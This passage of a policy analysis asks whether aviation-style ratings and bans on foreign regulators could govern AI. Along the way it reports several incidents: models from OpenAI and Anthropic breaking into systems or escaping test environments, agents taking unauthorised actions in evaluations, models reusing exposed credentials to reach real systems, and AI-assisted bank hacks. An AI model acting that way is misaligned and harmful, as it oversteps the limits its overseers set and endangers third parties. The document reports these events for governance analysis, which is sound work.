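The timing of the audit results also makes it harder to credit the bans with the improvement. Indonesia was under both restrictions from 2007, but the large improvement came after May 2014. By then it had a poor new audit to answer. A new president, Joko Widodo, took office that October, and the AirAsia crash followed in December. Any of these could have made reform more urgent. The bans may still have mattered, because the government had to satisfy American and European inspectors to get them lifted.

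National prestige may have been another motive. Indonesia lost its seat on ICAO's Council in 2001 and wanted it back. In April 2007, American officials assured the Indonesians that the downgrade would not affect how the United States judged their candidacy. Indonesia is still seeking a seat, and in 2026 it cited its audit score to support its bid.

The airlines' wish to expand is only partly a rival explanation. *Garuda off EU blacklist announces expansion* (Air Cargo News, 2009) reports that Garuda announced an expansion as soon as it left the EU list, and Business Traveller (2016) reports that it was seeking flights to the United States when the FAA restored Category 1. If Garuda pressed for reform to open these routes, its wish to expand was part of how a ban is supposed to work.

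Newer aircraft could have reduced accidents even if the regulator had not improved, but they cannot explain higher audit scores. Analysts quoted by Oxford Business Group thought poor maintenance and training were more serious problems than old aircraft. The Lion Air crash, in a nearly new jet, also showed that new aircraft still need good maintenance.

Part of the rise in Indonesia's score reflects worldwide improvement. Between 2007 and 2026, the world average rose by about 11 points and Indonesia's score by about 24, a difference of about 13 points, although ICAO changed its questions and audited many more states over that time. The bans could plausibly explain at most those 13 points, unless they also prevented a decline. Foreign aid, domestic politics and the shock of the crashes also contributed to the extra gain.

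Indonesia shows that a large country with a fast-growing airline industry can turn a below-average regulator into an above-average one in about a decade, but we can't tell from its case what would have happened without the bans.

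## Which AI rules and proposals resemble aviation's ratings and bans?

In 2007 Indonesia's airlines lost access to foreign markets largely because other governments distrusted the country's regulator. No government yet rates other countries' AI regulators and uses the ratings to restrict products from those countries' companies. The closest equivalent is a 2023 proposal for an international body that would certify how well each country regulates AI. Existing restrictions apply to AI models, individual companies or computer chips.

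### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving the supervision of companies to national regulators. They concentrate on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. Their system would work in four steps:

1. The organization agrees on minimum standards with national regulators.
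2. It assesses whether each country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
3. Members refuse to import AI products whose supply chains involve uncertified countries.
4. Members can also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to those countries.

If a company in an uncertified country trained a model and a manufacturer in a certified country built it into a phone, members would refuse the phone, even though its manufacturer has an approved regulator. Aviation has no rule this broad. The EU bans Nepal's airlines but does not refuse goods they have carried.

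Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could, for example, require three kinds of national licence. The first would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^24 arithmetic operations. The second would cover the companies that train them, and the third data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed AI companies and report customers who train frontier models.

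### What the proposal borrows

The split between an international auditor and national enforcement comes from ICAO and its counterpart for shipping. Trager and colleagues also cite the FAA's rating programme as an example of a government adding its own assessments. They write that the FAA can prohibit a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. In practice, airlines can continue existing flights under a Category 2 rating, so the proposed import ban is closer to the EU's bans on whole countries.

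Another model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It evaluates whether governments have the required rules and enforce them, and it publishes a "black" and a "grey" list of countries with weak controls. The grey list is milder than the proposed trade ban. FATF monitors grey-listed countries more closely but does not ask banks to apply extra checks to customers from those countries, and its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers.

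In a stricter version of the proposal, a country could keep its certificate only if it enforced the trade restrictions against uncertified countries, which would make enforcement the default. ICAO has no such rule, so each government can hope that another will take on the burden of acting on a bad audit. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version would be harder to agree on, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

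The organization could inspect AI companies at the request of countries that cannot afford a regulator, and those countries would impose any penalties themselves. Regional aviation bodies inspect for small states in a similar way, and the AI arrangement would probably depend just as much on national laws and enforcement.

To show that such a system is feasible, Trager and colleagues point out that worldwide aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew enormously. That comparison cannot separate ICAO's influence from the effect of better aircraft. They also cite Kyrgyzstan, where ICAO and several governments helped resolve a significant safety concern after a 2016 audit. But the EU kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines until 2026, so resolving ICAO's concern was not enough to make Europe trust the country's regulator.

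AI oversight faces a problem with secrecy that aviation hardly has. People who set standards for the most advanced models may need to know how companies build them, and could pass that knowledge to rivals. Under the proposal, national regulators would examine the companies and limit what the international body learned. But some governments would probably withhold information that the international body needed to write good standards.

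The trade restrictions would also have to comply with World Trade Organization rules. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions could comply, because the rules allow exceptions for safety and national security. A government might have to show that its ban contributed to its aim and that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. A ban on every product from a country would be harder to defend than a ban on one dangerous model.

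### Later alternatives and objections

Later papers disagree about whom an international body should check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would first test frontier models and later try out audits and inspections of data centres. Whether to inspect companies directly depends mainly on whether outsiders can trust a government to supervise its own leading companies. Direct inspection would help if they cannot, but it would expose more secrets. Trager and colleagues also object that the nuclear agency refers violations to the UN Security Council, where decisions are slow and political.

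Another approach is to certify the AI systems themselves. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends that accredited third parties check systems against shared standards, so that a company does not have to repeat the same tests in every market. A well-run company in a poorly regulated country could then qualify on its own merits, unlike a good airline under a country-wide ban. But a certificate for one system would show little about whether the home regulator would act if the company later became careless.

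Under the financial model, governments could regulate rented computing power through cloud companies, as they can regulate money through banks. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a company using its own computers has no such intermediary. The proposed licences for data centres would help only if the government knew where the large data centres were.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than design. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the view that governments are unlikely to create new agreements or institutions soon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies another obstacle to putting one common agreement into practice, which is that national rules take different legal forms. That study leaves out military and national security rules, partly because governments often do not publish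 them. The certification proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could pass while its armed forces developed dangerous systems without outside scrutiny.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) examines a new institution that governments are discussing. China first proposed it, and it is being designed around access to AI and economic development. If it offers countries technology without testing their regulators, those countries will have less reason to seek a safety certificate elsewhere.

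### What existing measures target

| Measure | What the government judges | What it restricts | Closest aviation equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model and the company that provides it | The model's sale or use in the EU | EASA's authorisation of individual airlines, but without prior approval |
| Italian and South Korean action on DeepSeek | How one company handles personal data | One service | A national ban on one airline |
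| US order on DeepSeek | The risk that data will reach China | Use by federal agencies | None |
| US rule on chips in data centres | Where the customer or its parent has its headquarters | Advanced chips | Sanctions on aircraft parts for Russia |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a company outside the EU must first appoint a representative there, although many free, open-source models are exempt. Providers must document their models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, ten times the example threshold in the certification proposal.

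The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers resemble EASA's checks on individual airlines, but the Commission does not approve models before release or assess how well a provider's home country supervises AI. A company from a country with no AI regulator therefore has the same duties as one from a country with a strict regulator.

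The first major test of these powers concerns two American companies. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the act covers the incidents. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

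The Commission is examining what the two companies did, not whether the United States supervised them properly, which would be one of the main questions in aviation.

### Blocks on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind it to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

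South Korea's action was milder and shorter. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025, on the advice of the country's privacy regulator. The suspension resembled a Category 2 rating in that existing users could continue. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after the company revised its privacy policy.

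Both cases were about privacy, so they provide no evidence about whether the model was dangerous in other ways. Neither authority assessed how China regulates AI.

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner came closer to judging a country. She reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because the company was transferring German users' data to China without adequate protection. EU privacy law lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has formally found adequate, and China is not one of them. The Commission assesses a country's laws and whether it has an effective, independent data protection authority. This assessment is the closest equivalent to an aviation rating in digital regulation, but it covers personal data, not AI safety.

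On 19 October 2026 the United States, citing national security, ordered government agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems because employees who used it might transfer sensitive data to China (The Express Tribune, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, 2026). The order also covers other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology (Kitson, *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*, 2026). Such applications are hard to track, and private use remains legal, according to Udinmwen (*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026). China's government objected that the United States was stretching the idea of national security (Mehrotra, *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies*, 2026).

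### The American rule on chips

The United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

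For example, a Malaysian data centre might rent a large number of chips to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chips would need a licence because the parent company is Chinese, so the company could not avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in another country, a move similar to registration shopping in aviation.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The stated reason is the risk that someone will divert the chips elsewhere. The US government has not judged how well these countries regulate AI, and a better AI regulator would not by itself end the requirement. Indonesia regained Category 1 by satisfying the FAA's published checklist, but the chip rule has no comparable test.

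The United States has also restricted access to finished models. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) reports that by 1 July 2026 the administration had told Anthropic not to let foreign citizens use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This export limit applied to foreigners regardless of how their own countries regulated AI.

### An assessment without penalties

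*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses 22 indicators to compare how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the international group that carried out the study for the World Internet Conference. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-authored the 2023 certification proposal. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. For some indicators, including the reporting of incidents and near misses, fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (at most seven) had stable arrangements.

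The pattern resembles ICAO's results, in which states generally do better at writing aviation laws than at making airlines correct faults. But Qiao and colleagues relied on public information, whereas FAA assessors examine regulators' own records. They also warn against treating their results as a judgement or ranking of countries, and a poor result leads to no restrictions.

### Rules where the leading developers are based

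An assessor would have little federal law to examine in the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

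The proposals differ in how much they would require before a model is released. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

US states have passed their own AI laws. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override those it considered "cumbersome", according to BISI's *US AI Framework and the Politics of Deregulation*. None of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws. Until Congress settles the matter, a foreign government rating American oversight would have to decide whether to assess the country as a whole or each state separately.

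China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng. Because this is still a plan, its standards cannot yet be compared with the EU's.

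Britain has no dedicated AI law. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The British government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may help write a common standard before it has its own AI law that others could assess.

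## Could exclusion stop unsafe AI from weakly regulated countries?

Exclusion could push some foreign developers to make their paid AI services safer, and a shortage of chips could slow the development of their next models. But exclusion could not keep out a model that anyone can download, or stop someone abroad from using an excluded model to break into computers in the country that excluded it. Ratings and bans suit aviation because it meets six conditions that AI meets only partly.

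| Condition | Aviation | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard | ICAO's annexes set minimum standards for 193 states. | Countries use different definitions and thresholds. |
| A regulator to rate | Nearly every state has an aviation authority or shares one. | Few countries have an AI regulator with power over developers. |
| A product that must physically arrive | An aircraft has to enter the country's airspace. | Chips have to arrive. Services and models travel over the internet. |
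| Harm that falls mainly on users | Most victims are on board. | Many victims never used the model. |
| A market the excluded party needs | Many airlines want routes to Europe or the United States. | Paid services need customers. Free models and criminals do not. |
| A measurable safety record | Investigators count accidents and airlines count flights. | Databases count incidents, but nobody counts total use. |

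### Standards, regulators and safety records

A government can rate foreign regulators fairly only against a standard that both sides accept. The EU and South Korea both have binding AI laws, but they disagree about which models should carry extra duties, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* shows. South Korea's threshold, 10^26 training operations, is ten times the EU's, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore give its developer extra duties in the EU but fall outside the Korean class. A European assessor who marked South Korea down for this would be applying European law, whereas the FAA can apply an ICAO annex.

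Finding a regulator to rate is even harder. The same study counted 144 public bodies that deal with AI in 20 jurisdictions, not including the United States and China. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI, four had enforcement powers, and one of those, in Kenya, had only been proposed in a bill. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding rule on general-purpose AI in force, and none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. An assessor might have to judge a ministry, a privacy authority and a banking supervisor together, and could still find that none of them can stop the release of a dangerous model.

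Safety records are no better. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. But AI use also grew, and the database has no measure of use comparable to the number of flights in aviation. A country with more reports may simply have more users or journalists.

Testing could partly fill this gap, because evaluators can run the same model many times without waiting for an accident. In ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. However, Qiao and colleagues point out that the same model can get different verdicts under different benchmarks and risk categories. Testing a model also doesn't measure the regulator in its home country.

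### One developer, three ways to supply a model

Suppose a developer based in country A, which hardly regulates AI, sells an online service to 500,000 customers in the EU for €20 a month. It earns €120 million a year from them, out of a worldwide turnover of €400 million.

The AI Act also covers foreign companies, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, so staying in A would not exempt the developer. The largest possible fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be €15 million, because 3 per cent of the developer's turnover is only €12 million. An order to withdraw the model would cost €120 million a year, so the developer has a strong reason to comply. If it refused, app stores and payment companies could cut it off from most customers.

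Some customers would still get access. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found attackers using "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models. Exclusion works best against ordinary customers and companies, which have little reason to seek out such resellers.

If the developer rents data centres in another country to train and run its models, the European rules still apply, because they depend on where the developer sells. But the move gives governments another point of control, the advanced chips in those data centres. Chips are the part of AI most like an aircraft, since someone has to deliver them to a particular building.

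Chinese companies already use such data centres. The Chinese business magazine Caijing reported in August 2026 that many of them were training models abroad and running them at home, where they had fewer advanced chips. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. A White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Most of this renting was legal at the time.

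According to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the American rule of November 2026 now restricts such renting, with a threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast comes from unnamed sources, and it implies that the loss would slow Moonshot but not stop it.

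The rule would restrict the developer in this example only if A were China or another country on the American list, regardless of how well A regulated AI. A government that wanted to use chips to enforce safety would have to make the licence depend on A's oversight of AI.

Finally, if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer again. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation of Chinese models in the United States, found that users can adapt such a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They can also remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee wants to promote American alternatives, but both points apply to open models from any country.

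Blacklisting an AI developer does not stop it from releasing potentially unsafe models. The Chinese company Zhipu is on the US Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. Zhipu has still released what NIST, the US standards agency, called the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks so far.

Governments can still forbid their own agencies to use the weights, and can act against companies that sell products containing them. Hosting sites can delete their copies. But *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported in July that a complete American ban would be nearly impossible to enforce. By mid-October the United States was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Chip controls may delay the developer's next model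 but cannot undo this release. Only A's government, or whoever supplied the computing power, could have prevented it.

The EU's AI Act has so far rarely been mentioned on Hugging Face, where developers share open models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched about 4.2 million descriptions, one million discussions and 73 million records of changes there, and found only a little over 1,500 mentions of the act. Their data run to September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Statements about compliance were mostly about who was responsible for it, not how it had been achieved. The small number of mentions does not prove that developers are breaking the law, because the act imposes few duties on most free models and a developer can comply without mentioning it.

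### Harm from models used elsewhere

When the EU bans an airline, the airline's aircraft stay out of European airspace. But an AI model can still harm a country that bans it, because someone elsewhere can use it to attack that country's computers.

AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026 and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used Artex, a Chinese tool that searches computer systems for weaknesses. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reported that Artex ran with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and an American one, Grok 4.6, in sessions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

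South Korea had kept DeepSeek out of its app stores for ten weeks in 2025. Repeating that would not have stopped an attacker who could use the model from another country or switch to an American one. The people whose records leaked may never have used any of these products. In aviation, by contrast, passengers can reduce their risk by choosing another airline. Even the Air India crash of 2025 killed far more people on board than on the ground.

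Better domestic security would have helped whichever model the attacker chose. Korean regulators found deficiencies at 130 (23 per cent) of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. The British cyber agency says that AI-assisted attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, though faster and more cheaply. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried that AI now let people hack "with ease even without specialized skills", according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*.

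A model can also cause harm before its developer sells it anywhere. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. A foreign sales ban would not have prevented this, and the danger did not come from a remote country with a neglected regulator, since all four companies are American.

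The developer's own government can do much more than a foreign one. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 offline worldwide, three days after Fable's public release, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The government cited a claimed way around the safeguards. A European order could have removed the models only from Europe. This difference in reach is the best argument for judging foreign regulators as well as foreign products, since a good regulator can act before release and protect people everywhere. Even the American order would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the models' weights.

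### Who the weak jurisdictions would be

Twelve of the 16 countries whose airlines the EU bans are African, and most can do little to retaliate. The most capable AI developers, by contrast, are in the United States and China. If a weak jurisdiction is one that lacks the capacity or the will to enforce accepted standards, the United States could receive a poor rating, because it has no federal law on frontier AI. China has binding rules, but an outside assessor would need to see how officials enforce them.

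Excluding either country would have serious drawbacks. The EU has no close substitute for the leading American models. According to published estimates, Mistral, the best-known French developer, has not trained a model above the 10^26 operations that Californian law uses to define the frontier. The United States has shown that it can withhold its companies' models from foreigners, so it could respond to a European ban by restricting access to other American models.

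Such concerns have affected American policy toward China. In 2025, a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the administration had still not listed them, because it feared raising tensions with Beijing. When the administration barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek that October, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026). China could also use its models for leverage. The House committee found that American businesses increasingly rely on them, and it cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

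Poorer countries would probably get many of the lowest ratings even though few of them train frontier models. In the assessment by Qiao and colleagues, the 11 countries outside the high-income group were substantially less prepared than the 13 within it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) adds that frameworks from Europe and other rich countries are spreading although most poorer countries did not help write them. Ratings based on those frameworks would invite the complaint that African governments already make about the EU's airline bans. Such ratings would also mostly restrict small companies that pose little danger to anyone abroad.

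A poor country's oversight could still matter if it hosted large data centres, or if a developer moved there to escape stricter rules.

### Do developers adapt or leave?

Developers usually release their models in Europe, though sometimes late. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 per cent of them later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all. In Britain the figure was 7 per cent. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. In 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*, it refused to release a multimodal Llama model there but planned to offer it elsewhere under an open licence.

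GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and refusals to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But its data end before the Commission could enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, so they cannot show how companies respond to the threat of a fine. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model. The companies may have learned to comply, or regulators may have made the rules clearer.

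OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model before the Commission could demand it. In May, the Commission was still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, and a spokesperson said it would get access "if needed" once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

It is less clear whether European rules make products safer elsewhere. The study of 20 jurisdictions describes two views. In the first, a company can sell the same model everywhere and, at little cost, add the required documents only for European customers. In the second, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code would probably apply them worldwide because making a separate version for each market would be expensive. The answer may depend on the rule. A duty to publish a summary of the training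 data changes only the paperwork, while a duty to reduce a model's ability to help build weapons changes the model.

There is less evidence that developers move to avoid safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight, and other warnings that founders will leave for places such as Dubai. These predictions come from an industry that wants lighter rules. The paper responds that China's supposed lack of regulation is largely a myth.

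Chinese companies moved computing to south-east Asia to get chips, not to find a lenient safety regulator, but their moves show that training can cross borders quickly when a company has enough to gain. Customers might move too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limits on access to models may make AI less safe. That could happen if customers turned to offshore providers that are harder for governments to monitor.

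The design of a rule affects how much a company gains by moving. If governments rated home countries, a developer could put its head office in a country with a good rating and keep its engineers elsewhere. Aviation tries to prevent this by requiring an airline's certificate to come from the country of its principal place of business. AI would need a similar test, but a developer may have its managers, researchers and computers in three different countries. The EU avoids the problem by regulating whoever sells in its market, and the American chip rule does so by basing restrictions on a customer's ultimate parent company.

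### What could transfer from aviation

Published assessments of regulators are the easiest of aviation's tools to copy, because they need no power over foreign companies and work even if a product cannot be kept out. They could cover the United States and China as well as countries with few developers. An assessor should check, for example, whether a regulator can inspect a model before release and whether it has ever made a developer correct a fault. The work by Qiao and colleagues is a start, but visits and a sample of internal records, as in the FAA's assessments, would make it harder for a regulator to pass just by having good written rules.

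The results would have to expire sooner than the FAA's two-year limit on old information, because a developer working at Moonshot's usual pace could release four major models in two years.

As in aviation, outside experts could also help fill common gaps in testing and incident reporting with shared tools and training. Donors should attach conditions to this help, because training achieves little if inspectors lack legal powers, as in Suriname. For example, a donor could pay for a testing team once parliament had given the regulator power to stop a release. Countries that want advanced chips for their data centres would have another reason to reform if better oversight made licences easier to get.

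Data centres are a promising place to start because they are easier to find than copies of a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests borrowing a method from the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review one another's controls on money laundering. Governments could use the same kind of peer review to check whether computing providers know who their customers are, without first negotiating a treaty.

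Any restriction would also need defined conditions for lifting it. Kyrgyzstan knew it had to pass a new law, recertify its airlines and satisfy visiting inspectors before the EU would lift its ban. An AI regulator could face similar steps, along with written findings, a deadline for the assessors' reply and closer checks for a period after the restriction ends.
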